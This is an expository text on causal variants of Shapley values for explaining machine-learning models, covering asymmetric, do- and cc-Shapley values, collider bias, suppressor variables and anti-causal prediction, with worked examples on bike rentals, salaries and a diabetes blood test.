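The conditional and causal columns agree for the chain only because the model ignores the season. Suppose the model also adds 5 rentals per point of season score, so it predicts 80, and a day's expected season score is half its extra degrees. The general formulas in the supplement by Heskes and colleagues then give the following credits.

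| | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 20 | 60 |
| Conditional | 22.5 | 57.5 |
| Causal, chain | 30 | 50 |

The conditional values shift 7.5 of the credit from season to temperature. Observing a warm day raises the expected season score, and temperature gets the credit for that change. This anti-causal effect occurs even though the arrow points the way the analyst would expect.

### Putting causes before effects

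Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed a different remedy. They keep the conditional value function and restrict the orders in which features can enter. An asymmetric Shapley value is

φ_i = Σ_π w(π) × ( v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) )

where π is an order and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Frye and colleagues give equal weight to the orders that place every known cause before its effects, and no weight to the rest. The credits still add up to the same total, but features that contribute equally to every coalition no longer have to receive equal credit.

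Proponents of asymmetric values argue that equal credit is undesirable when one feature determines another. In the earlier example of two features that always match, the model returned the first and ignored the second, and conditional values gave each 0.25. Asymmetric values give the full 0.5 to whichever feature causes the other. If the second causes the first, all the credit therefore goes to a feature the model never uses.

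The restriction removes the error in the fork. X2 causes X1, so X2 has to enter first and gets 60, and X1 adds nothing once X2 is known. The restriction also works in any other graph without cycles or hidden common causes, because a coalition that contains all the causes of its members has no open back-door path. Observing its features therefore gives the same value as setting them.

In the salary example, the only allowed order is age, then education, then seniority. The expected salary probability rises from 0.3925 to 0.6925, 0.855 and finally 0.9.

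| | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.300 | 0.163 | 0.045 |
| do-Shapley values | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.111 |

Neither row contains a back-door error. They differ because the asymmetric values credit age with its whole effect, including the part that runs through education and seniority, and credit the later features only with what they add. The do-Shapley values also count orders in which education or seniority is set before age.

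The method fails when the two features share a hidden common cause. In the confounder model, neither obesity nor apnea causes the other, so the method allows both orders and gives the conditional result.

| Causal model | Asymmetric, observing | Asymmetric, setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20, 40 | 20, 40 |
| Fork | 0, 60 | 0, 60 |
| Confounder | 10, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Cycle | 10, 50 | 10, 50 |

Knowing the order isn't enough either. Suppose obesity does worsen apnea, but by only 0.2 per unit, and a hidden predisposition accounts for the rest of the association. Obesity now enters first and gets a credit of 20, although setting it would change the prediction by only 10 × 0.2 × 4 = 8. Heskes and colleagues point out that choosing the order and choosing between observing and setting are separate decisions. The right-hand column combines both remedies. The software described in *shapr* (2025) has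 users specify a partial causal order and, for causal values, which groups of features are confounded.

Researchers still use asymmetric values with observation. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) used them in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* to study relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genetic data to clinical variables often improves predictions only a little, which can make the genes look irrelevant even though disease state may carry much of their effect. The method therefore adds genes before disease state. With only these two features, the genes get credit for the effect that runs through disease state, as in a standard mediation analysis. The direction between the genes and other variables, such as age and tumour site, may be unknown, so the calculation allows both orders. Any association between them that comes from a hidden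 common cause would still produce credit.

Using fewer orders can also reduce computation. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves that in some settings asymmetric values take only polynomial time to compute exactly, while ordinary conditional values are intractable.

### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues tested the methods on bike rental data from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on seven features: a time trend, two variables for the season and four for the weather. Their causal order put the trend first, then the season, then the weather. Marginal values attributed the predictions mainly to temperature, while causal values gave the season much more credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter.

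They then compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 °C on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for each day. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on the season, and causal values fell in between.

The simple model with 10 rentals per degree shows why. Suppose the yearly average is 15 °C, while 16 °C is normal for the October day and 5 °C for the December day. At 13 °C, the model predicts 20 fewer rentals than average on both days.

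| | October: season, temperature | December: season, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, −20 | 0, −20 |
| Causal | 5, −25 | −50, 30 |
| Asymmetric | 10, −30 | −100, 80 |

Marginal values treat 13 °C as slightly cold on both days. Asymmetric and causal values treat it as cold for October and warm for December, so temperature lowers the October prediction and raises the December one. Asymmetric values give the season its full effect. Causal values give it half, because in half of the orders the temperature is already fixed when the season enters.

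One reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues objected that since the two days had nearly equal temperatures, any difference between their predictions should be credited to the season, and asked why causal values gave the season less credit than asymmetric values did. But the predictions differ by only 124 rentals. The attributions mostly compare each day with the average day, not with each other, and in December the season can get a large negative credit while the temperature gets a large positive one.

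The reviewer was more justified in calling the evidence thin. The main test used one dataset and one trained model, and nobody knows the correct attribution for either day. Heskes and colleagues also had no account of how the weather variables affect each other, so they treated these variables as a cycle. Within that group, causal values still treat an observation as though it were an intervention.

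In a second test, reported in the supplement, the choice matters less. A small neural network predicted dementia or mild cognitive impairment from age, gender, education, the genetic risk factor APOE4 and three biological markers. The features were only weakly related, so marginal and causal values were similar. Asymmetric values emphasized APOE4 more, giving it all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta, one of the markers. *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* (Bucur, 2025) lists, among later uses, a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic conditions that considered three plausible causal orders instead of relying on one.

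### An arrow with no strength

Asymmetric values can change abruptly when an analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with their exclusive-or model from earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Here the features are independent, and the average prediction is ½ whether one feature is known or neither is. When the output is 1, the feature that enters second therefore gets the full ½. Averaging over both orders gives each feature ¼.

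Adding an arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second doesn't change the data, the model or the effect of any intervention, but the first feature must now always enter first. Its credit falls from ¼ to 0, and the second feature's rises from ¼ to ½. Causal values that average over all orders stay at ¼ each. Analysts often have to decide whether to draw an arrow for a weak effect, and here that decision can move half of the credit.

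The bike model has no such jump. At α = 0, all three patterns give 0 to the season and 60 to the temperature. The exclusive-or model is prone to the jump because each feature's contribution depends on the value of the other. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, likewise found several cases where asymmetric values gave counter-intuitive results. They found that the method has desirable properties for generalized additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature.

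### Which order to use

Frye and colleagues use both the causal order and its reverse. In their first experiment, a neural network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features. Its asymmetric value accounted for about 3 percent of the model's accuracy.

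The second experiment simulated college admissions. In one dataset, 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women were admitted, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. This time department choice entered before gender, even though gender affects department choice. Gender got no credit in the first dataset and substantial credit in the second, so the method detected the unfair advantage from referrals.

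The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020), but one reviewer complained that readers would not know when or why to use either order. The meta-review called this an "unaddressed concern".

The two orders measure different effects. In the bike chain, putting the season first gives it 20, which is the change in the prediction from setting the season and letting the temperature follow. Putting the temperature first gives the season 0, because the season adds nothing once the temperature is known. The admissions test is like the second order, since it checks whether gender still matters once department choice is known. The causal graph shows which features are upstream, but the analyst has to decide which effects the explanation should count.

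The reversed order also brings back the anti-causal error for features that enter early. In the fork, temperature enters before season and gets a credit of 20 for hotel occupancy, twice the error of ordinary conditional values. In the admissions data with referrals, department choice is evidence of gender, so the credit for department choice can include some of the effect of the referrals. Only gender's credit can be used to answer the fairness question, and only if no hidden variable affects both department choice and admission.

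Choosing between the causal order and an average over all orders is harder, because neither necessarily contains a back-door error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses a model that uses two features equally, where the first fully determines the second. If the model adds them, and each has a value of 1 and a mean of 0, then causal Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, while the causal order gives 2 and 0. The second feature keeps some credit under causal Shapley values because half of the orders set it before its cause. Heskes and colleagues suggest using the causal order for events with a clear sequence in time, since people tend to trace these to a root cause, and averaging when the graph may be wrong, since that is safer. They base this on psychological theories and leave user studies to future work. The meta-reviewer of their paper asked for complex cases in which giving all the credit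 to the root cause would be wrong.

All these comparisons place the outcome after the features. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that asymmetric values can give a mediated feature quite different credit when the outcome causes the features instead.

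## When does conditioning on another feature remove, create or reverse credit?

Conditional Shapley values measure what a feature adds once other features have been observed. Conditioning on those other features can make the feature's credit more or less accurate, depending on how they relate causally to the feature and the outcome.

In this linear example, X is the feature whose credit is in question, Z is another feature and Y is the outcome. The last two columns give the slope of Y on X (the change in expected Y for each extra unit of X), first with Z unknown and then among cases with equal Z.

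| Role of Z | Equations | Real effect of X | Slope, Z unknown | Slope, Z known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X = Z + noise, Y = Z + noise | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mediator | Z = 0.5X + noise, Y = Z + noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Collider | Z = X + Y + noise | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Collider, and X affects Y | Y = 0.5X + noise, Z = X + Y + noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

All the noise is normally distributed. In the mediator row, X has variance 2 and the noise in Z has variance 0.5. Every other independent quantity has variance 1.

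Conditioning on Z removes false credit when Z is a confounder, but it removes real credit when Z is a mediator, because X then affects Y only through Z. With these variances, the first two rows produce the same distribution of data, so no statistical test on X, Y and Z can show whether an analyst should condition on Z.

Conditioning on the collider creates false credit. Z is the sum of X, Y and noise, so for a given Z, a larger X leaves less of the sum for Y to make up. In the last row, this makes a real positive effect look negative. Reversals are sometimes correct, though. In the earlier drug trial, comparing patients of the same sex showed that a drug that had looked harmful was beneficial.

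### The Table 2 fallacy

A regression with several inputs conditions each of them on all the others. A variable that confounds one effect may mediate another, so the coefficients may mean different kinds of things. Readers tend to assume that they all mean the same kind of thing, a mistake epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a guide from the makers of the causal-graph program DAGitty, explains that the first table in an epidemiological article usually describes the data and the second lists the regression results.

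Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, give the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. In their graph, age affects smoking, age and smoking both affect the chance of infection, and all three affect stroke. Age and smoking confound the effect of HIV, so the regression includes them:

log odds of stroke = β0 + β1 × HIV + β2 × smoking + β3 × age

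Here β1 is the total effect of HIV among people of the same age and smoking level. But β2 is only a direct effect of smoking, because the regression holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. β3 leaves out even more, because the regression holds both smoking and HIV fixed.

The earlier salary example shows how large the difference can be. Its model, f = 0.1 + 0.5e + 0.3s, is also what a regression of salary on age, education and seniority would find.

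| | Coefficient | Total effect on the chance of a high salary |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.40 |
| Education | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Seniority | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Only the coefficient of seniority is a total effect. An analyst would get the total effect of education by regressing salary on education and age, without seniority, and the total effect of age by regressing salary on age alone.

Suppose an unmeasured variable U affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient β1 is still correct, because conditioning on smoking blocks the path from HIV through smoking to U. But U confounds the smoking coefficient β2. It also distorts the age coefficient β3, even though U and age are otherwise unrelated, because smoking is a collider on the path age → smoking ← U → stroke, and conditioning on smoking opens that path. The regression still has to condition on smoking to get the effect of HIV right. U can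 also produce a misleading interaction. If HIV appears more dangerous for smokers, the reason may be U, in which case giving up smoking would not reduce the danger from HIV.

Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each effect. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and advises against reporting the other coefficients. *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) says that one model can provide several total effects, but only in very restrictive circumstances, such as when the inputs do not affect one another and share no hidden causes with the outcome.

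A Shapley value averages over many such regressions, so it mixes total effects with direct ones. When the features include colliders, some terms in the average are wrong.

### A large breakfast and a blood test

In the stroke and salary examples, the outcome comes last. Colliders are more common when the outcome causes some of the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. A patient who should have fasted eats breakfast first, and the measured glucose is

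G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast (for example, in grams), with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have diabetes, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. What patients eat that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, so the graph is C → G ← Y and glucose is a collider.

To find the probability of diabetes, first subtract the part of the glucose that breakfast explains. This leaves r = G − 85 − 0.4C, which is normally distributed around 0 for patients without diabetes and around 40 for patients with it. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of diabetes are

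log(0.15/0.85) + (r² − (r − 40)²) / (2 × 10²) = −1.73 + 0.4r − 8 = 0.4(r − 24.3)

The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts log odds to a probability. Substituting for r gives

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ( 0.4(G − 0.4C − 109.3) )

Suppose that glucose is 135. If the doctor doesn't know what the patient ate, the variation in breakfasts acts as extra noise, and the probability of diabetes is 0.37. The Shapley value of a 100-gram breakfast is then

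φ_C = ½ ( P(Y | C) − P(Y) ) + ½ ( P(Y | G, C) − P(Y | G) ) = ½ (0.15 − 0.15) + ½ (0.003 − 0.37) = −0.18

| Carbohydrates | Probability of diabetes at G = 135 | Credit for carbohydrates | Credit for glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.996 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.003 | −0.18 | 0.04 |

Carbohydrates get credit only in the order where glucose enters first. A large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes, but a small one does not, so diabetes becomes almost certain. Even an average breakfast of 60 grams gets positive credit, because patients with a reading of 135 have eaten 74 grams on average.

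The probabilities in the table are correct, and a doctor who knows about the breakfast should use them. But the negative credit is not evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. A reader could easily draw that kind of wrong conclusion about a less familiar feature. In another of Martin and Haufe's synthetic examples, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes but gets negative credit, because the model also uses blood sugar measurements that depend on both body mass index and diabetes.

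### Observing the other feature or setting it

Martin and Haufe tabulate how a path between a feature and the outcome changes when an analyst observes another feature, K, and when the analyst sets K instead.

| Position of K | Observing K | Setting K |
|---|---|---|
| In a chain on the path (→ K →) | Blocks the path | Blocks the path |
| In a fork on the path (← K →) | Blocks the path | Blocks the path |
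| A collider on the path (→ K ←) | Can open the path | Leaves it blocked |
| Off the path, but a descendant of a collider on it | Can open the path | Leaves it blocked |
| Anywhere else | No change | No change |

Observing a collider K can open the path, but another collider on the path may still block it. Setting K by intervention never opens the path, because the intervention removes the arrows into K.

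The two columns differ only for colliders and their descendants. Among patients observed to have a glucose level of 135, breakfast is associated with diabetes. But if a doctor used a drip to bring every patient to 135, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, and 15 percent of patients would have diabetes whatever they had eaten. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, sets the other features by intervention, as the drip does, and gives breakfast no credit.

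Setting K does not help with mediators, because the chain row is the same in both columns.

### Features that cancel noise

Carbohydrate intake does not predict diabetes on its own, but knowing it makes glucose a much better test for the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it helps suppress noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe define the term more broadly, to include features that do predict the outcome on their own, as long as a path with a collider connects them to the outcome.

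In the diabetes model, carbohydrates act as a suppressor. The model's log odds are 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7, where G is glucose and C is the grams of carbohydrates eaten at breakfast. Ten extra grams raise glucose by 4, which adds 1.6 to the log odds, but the carbohydrate term subtracts 1.6. The negative weight cancels the effect that breakfast has through glucose, so eating more would not change the model's expected log odds.

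The model learns this weight in training, so switching from conditional to marginal Shapley values doesn't remove the credit. For the 100-gram breakfast, the marginal Shapley value on the log-odds scale is −0.16 × (100 − 60) = −6.4.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age as a suppressor to correct the blood pressure reading. The paper also points out that a model might give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove its influence from another feature. An auditor who sees only the attribution could mistake this correction for discrimination.

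The weight on a suppressor can be larger than the weight on the feature that carries the information. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) starts with two channels of brain data. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the weights are 1 and −1.

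In their next example, the channel that contains only noise gets twice the weight of the informative one. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. The noise has variance 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. The best estimate of the noise in channel 1 is therefore −0.30/0.15 = −2 times channel 2. The best linear classifier subtracts this estimate by computing x1 + 2x2, which reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 and raises the correlation with the experimental condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

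Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who treated such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place. They propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the classifier's output, which they call an activation pattern. For channel 2, the covariance is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.

### Which methods credit a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the answer for many popular methods. In their data, the outcome y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, x1 is y plus noise, and x2 is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best classifier gives the features the weights

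w1 = α and w2 = −αc × s1/s2, where α = 1/√(1 + (c × s1/s2)²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the two features look equally important.

| Method | How it scores a feature | Score for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output when the feature changes slightly | w2 |
| LIME | Weight in a simple linear model fitted around one input | Proportional to w2 |
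| Marginal Shapley values | As defined earlier | w2x2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | As defined earlier | ½w2x2 plus a term that depends on x1 |
| Permutation importance | Increase in error after shuffling the feature | 2α²c²s1² |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that flips the decision | Includes a change to x2 |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
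| M-plot | Expected output given the feature alone | 0 |
| FIRM | Standard deviation of that expected output | 0 |

Partial dependence plots and integrated gradients also credit the suppressor. Conditional Shapley values do too because, as in the breakfast example, the suppressor adds nothing when it enters first but adds something once x1 is known.

One version of Shapley values gives the suppressor no credit. It divides R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains, using the weights of a single full model. But the suppressor gets credit again if the analyst trains a separate model for each coalition, as the original method requires. Martin and Haufe add that the favourable result holds only for this example and the single-model shortcut.

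An explanation that credits a suppressor passes common tests of whether it is "faithful" to the model. These tests remove or scramble the features that the explanation ranks highly and check whether the predictions get worse, and removing a suppressor does make them worse. That is the right result for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs, but it doesn't show that the feature is associated with the outcome.

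The formulas cover only two features and a linear model, but simulations gave similar results. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs, were among the methods that failed to reject suppressors in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). According to the same study, the size of the problem in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields.

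### Corrections for more complex models

Two groups extended activation patterns beyond linear models in 2025. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, did so for generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add the results. The curve for a suppressor is not flat, because the model uses the suppressor to cancel noise. This can mislead the many people who consider these models easy to interpret because they can look at each curve. Their method, PatternGAM, rescales each curve by fitting it to the outcome on its own, which flattens the curve of a feature that has no association with the outcome.

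Clark and colleagues applied the method to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, to examine a model that predicts deaths. Their 2026 presentation describes three kinds of feature whose role in the model differs from their association with mortality. Conditioning on the other features created credit for the first kind, which the model uses although they carry no information about mortality. It reversed credit for the second kind, which are somewhat informative, but which the model uses in the opposite direction to their association with mortality. It removed credit for the third kind, which predict mortality on their own, but which the model does not use once it has the other features.

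*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, a method for correcting explanations of individual predictions. PatternLocal starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, such as LIME provides. Using nearby training cases, it then replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the approximation's output, divided by the variance of the output.

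One test of PatternLocal uses three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the outcome depends only on whether the signals s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best model computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which removes the noise d and equals s1s2. Near a case with s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, the gradients for x1, x2 and x3 are −1, 2 and 3, so x3 appears to matter most even though it contains only noise. PatternLocal reduces the credit for x3 to zero in theory and almost to zero in simulation.

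The proof assumes that the nearby cases have the same covariances as the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood, the three features would vary almost independently, and the noise channel would get its credit back. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features are correlated, but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on images in which Tetris-like shapes determine the class and the surrounding pixels contain noise. It beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. It still beat them when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, but it did no better, and sometimes worse, than simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model. The filters lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, whose edges are less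 distinct. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input and images that line up with one another, as medical scans usually do.

### Scoring each feature alone

Activation patterns and their successors relate each feature separately to the outcome or the model's output. The simplest score of this kind is E[Y | X] − E[Y], the change in the expected outcome after observing only that feature. It cannot introduce collider bias through the other features, because it doesn't condition on them. In the breakfast example, the score for carbohydrates is 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. Wilming and colleagues require, at minimum, that a feature get credit only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

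Meeting the requirement doesn't make the credit causal. Confounders still have their full effect, so ice cream sales would get credit for predicting crime.

Scoring each feature on its own also misses interactions. Suppose the outcome is the exclusive-or of two independent coin flips, X1 and X2. As in the earlier exclusive-or model, knowing only one flip leaves the expected outcome at ½, so both features score zero even though together they determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two 0/1 variables, but the example fails as printed because observing X1 = 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives X1 a nonzero score. The example works if the variables take the values −1 and 1, because the product is then equivalent to an exclusive-or.

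No score computed from the data alone can credit features like these and still reject suppressors. Suppose Y is a one-bit secret message, X2 is a random key, and X1 is the encrypted message, the exclusive-or of Y and X2. The key has no effect on the message and is a pure suppressor, useful only for decrypting X1. But X1, X2 and Y have the same joint distribution as in the coin-flip example, where X2 is a cause of the outcome. In both cases, scoring each feature alone gives X2 zero, and conditional Shapley values give it ¼ when Y is 1.

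## What should a feature be credited with when the outcome causes it?

A doctor who diagnoses diabetes from a blood test infers a cause from its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* describes such anti-causal prediction as ubiquitous in machine learning. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many classifiers work this way.

In a diagnosis, the disease produces the test result, so the stable part of the problem is P(x | y), the distribution of results among people with and without the disease. The doctor needs P(y | x), which also depends on how common the disease is. In the earlier breakfast example, 15 percent of patients have diabetes, and a glucose reading of 135 means a 37 percent chance of diabetes if the doctor doesn't know what the patient ate. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have diabetes, the same reading would mean a 77 percent chance, although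 the test works the same way.

When the outcome causes the feature, readings without diagnoses can also help train a model. Readings average 109 in patients without diabetes and 149 in patients with it, so a large enough collection gives some indication of where to separate the two groups. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* argues that extra unlabelled inputs don't help when the features cause the outcome, because the distribution of the causes contains no information about the mechanism that turns them into the outcome.

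### Why blocking every back-door path leaves no credit

If a feature has no effect on the outcome, any path that starts with an arrow out of the feature must change direction before it reaches the outcome. The first variable where it does so is a collider, which blocks the path. Every open path therefore starts with an arrow into the feature, which makes it a back-door path. Blocking all the back-door paths removes the whole association, so the feature gets no credit.

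The back-door path for the glucose reading is glucose ← diabetes. No variable lies between the two, so an analyst can't block the path by adjusting for one. An intervention blocks it by deleting the arrow, as the drip did in the earlier example.

do-Shapley values therefore give no credit to anything in this example. They average the differences E[Y | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[Y | do(x_S)], and both expectations are 0.15 for every coalition. Jung and colleagues intended this, as their causal irrelevance property shows, and they assume that the outcome comes last in the causal order.

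Intrinsic causal contributions are also zero for a feature that the outcome causes. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) measure how much of the uncertainty about a target each variable adds, beyond what it inherits from its own causes. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. Suppose that A's delay has a variance of 9, B adds its own delay with a variance of 4, and C adds its own with a variance of 1, so that C's total delay has a variance of 14. Holding B's delay fixed would remove 13 of this, but B's intrinsic contribution is only 4, because the other 9 came from A.

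To calculate these contributions, the method writes the target as a function of the independent noise terms N_1, …, N_n, one for each variable. Given a set T of noise terms that are already known, the contribution of variable j is

ψ(target | N_T) − ψ(target | N_T, N_j)

where ψ is a measure of the remaining uncertainty, such as the conditional variance. A Shapley average over the sets T removes the dependence on order. In the breakfast example, diabetes depends on neither the breakfast nor the noise in the glucose reading, so learning about these leaves its variance at 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. All of that uncertainty belongs to diabetes itself.

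### The same blood test under other methods

Martin and Haufe use the breakfast example to compare several causal versions of Shapley values with their own method, cc-Shapley. The table gives the credits for a patient with a reading of 135 after a 100-gram breakfast. The patient's probability of diabetes is 0.003, which is 0.147 below the average.

| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
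| Conditional Shapley values | −0.183 | 0.036 | −0.147 |
| do-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values of the model's output | −0.279 | 0.132 | −0.147 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values of the outcome | 0 | −0.147 | −0.147 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Causal Shapley values give carbohydrates even more negative credit than conditional ones do. Patients observed to have a glucose reading of 135 have eaten 74 grams of carbohydrates on average, and their average probability of diabetes is 0.37. Setting glucose to 135 leaves the average breakfast at 60 grams. With fewer carbohydrates to explain the reading, the model's average output is higher, at 0.56. Learning that the patient ate 100 grams lowers the output to 0.003 in both cases, so the drop is larger under the intervention.

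Intervening doesn't help here because the model's output, unlike the disease, is an effect of both features. The negative credit correctly describes the model, since entering more carbohydrates with the same glucose reading lowers the output. Martin and Haufe call this credit false, but it is false only as a claim about diabetes.

Asymmetric values, which let causes enter before their effects, were also designed for the model's output. Martin and Haufe replace the output with the outcome itself, which changes nothing if the model is optimal. Carbohydrates enter first and get no credit, because the amount eaten at breakfast does not predict diabetes on its own, so glucose gets the full −0.147. Its credit is negative because a reading of 135 is fairly low after 100 grams of carbohydrates. Patients who eat that much average 125 without diabetes and 165 with it.

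This solution fails when the outcome acts through a mediator. Suppose more severe diabetes raises blood glucose, and higher glucose makes patients thirstier. Thirst is then a symptom of diabetes, but glucose has to enter first because it causes thirst. Once glucose is known, thirst adds no information about diabetes, so it gets zero credit. If both causal arrows pointed the other way, thirst would enter first and get credit for everything it predicts.

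### Observing one feature and setting the others

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values (short for "causal context") treat the feature being scored differently from the features that provide its context. The method observes the feature and sets the others by intervention:

φ_cc(X_j) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{j}} w(S) × ( E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

Here w(S) is the usual Shapley weight, so the result is the feature's average importance in a randomly chosen context.

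In the breakfast example, setting glucose leaves breakfast and diabetes unrelated, so carbohydrates get zero credit in both contexts. Glucose keeps its association with diabetes because the method treats it as observed. Knowing the breakfast makes glucose a more accurate test, and glucose gets the credit for that improvement.

The same reasoning applies to any feature with no open path to the outcome, which means every path between them contains a collider. Setting other features only deletes arrows, so it can't create a path, and unlike observing them, it can't open a blocked one. The feature therefore remains independent of the outcome in every context, and each term in the sum is zero.

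This lets the method handle the encrypted message case, where no score based on data alone could succeed. When the outcome is 1, each of the two coin flips gets ¼, because setting one makes the other decisive. In the encrypted message case, the key gets 0 and the encrypted text gets ¼.

However, cc-Shapley values don't remove confounding, because observing the scored feature leaves that feature's back-door paths open. In the earlier salary example, the older graduate's seniority would get a cc-Shapley value of 0.188, slightly above its conditional value of 0.185 and well above its do-Shapley value of 0.111. The method has to leave these paths open because a symptom's only connection to the disease may be a back-door path.

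### Why the credits no longer add up

Ordinary Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average because each coalition has a single value, whatever order its members entered in. With cc-Shapley values, the last feature to enter is observed and the others are set, so the order matters. For the patient with the 100-gram breakfast, observing glucose after setting carbohydrates gives a probability of 0.003. Observing carbohydrates after setting glucose gives 0.15. The two credits add up to 0.036, but the prediction is 0.147 below average.

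The total can also be too large. In the thirst example, suppose all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, neighbours in the chain have a correlation of 0.8, and the relationships are linear with normal noise. Thirst and severity then have a correlation of 0.64, whichever way the arrows point. For a patient who scores 1 on both thirst and glucose, the predicted severity is 0.8.

| Method | Thirst → glucose → severity: thirst, glucose | Severity → glucose → thirst: thirst, glucose |
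|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.32, 0.48 | 0.32, 0.48 |
| do-Shapley | 0.32, 0.48 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric, of the outcome | 0.64, 0.16 | 0, 0.80 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.32, 0.48 | 0.32, 0.80 |

Thirst gets the same cc-Shapley value in both directions, which was Martin and Haufe's reason for preferring their method to asymmetric values. But when severity comes first, the credits for thirst and glucose add up to 1.12, so cc-Shapley values can't be read as shares of a prediction. Setting a patient's thirst gives no information about their glucose or their diabetes, so glucose keeps its full credit of 0.8, and thirst gets credit for some of the same information.

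### Three tests of cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear models, each with eight features and an outcome. Each possible causal arrow had an 80 percent chance of being included, and its strength was random. In each model they measured the slope of the outcome on the feature X1 in three ways: alone, with a second feature, X2, observed, and with X2 set by intervention. They inferred the causal graph from the data with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, which was possible because the relationships were linear and the noise was not normally distributed.

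Where X2 acted almost entirely as a collider between X1 and the outcome, observing X2 usually moved the slope far from its value for X1 alone, while setting X2 left it unchanged. The theory predicts this result, so the experiment mainly shows that the estimation works and that collider bias can be large in ordinary-looking models. It tested only a single context feature, not complete cc-Shapley values.

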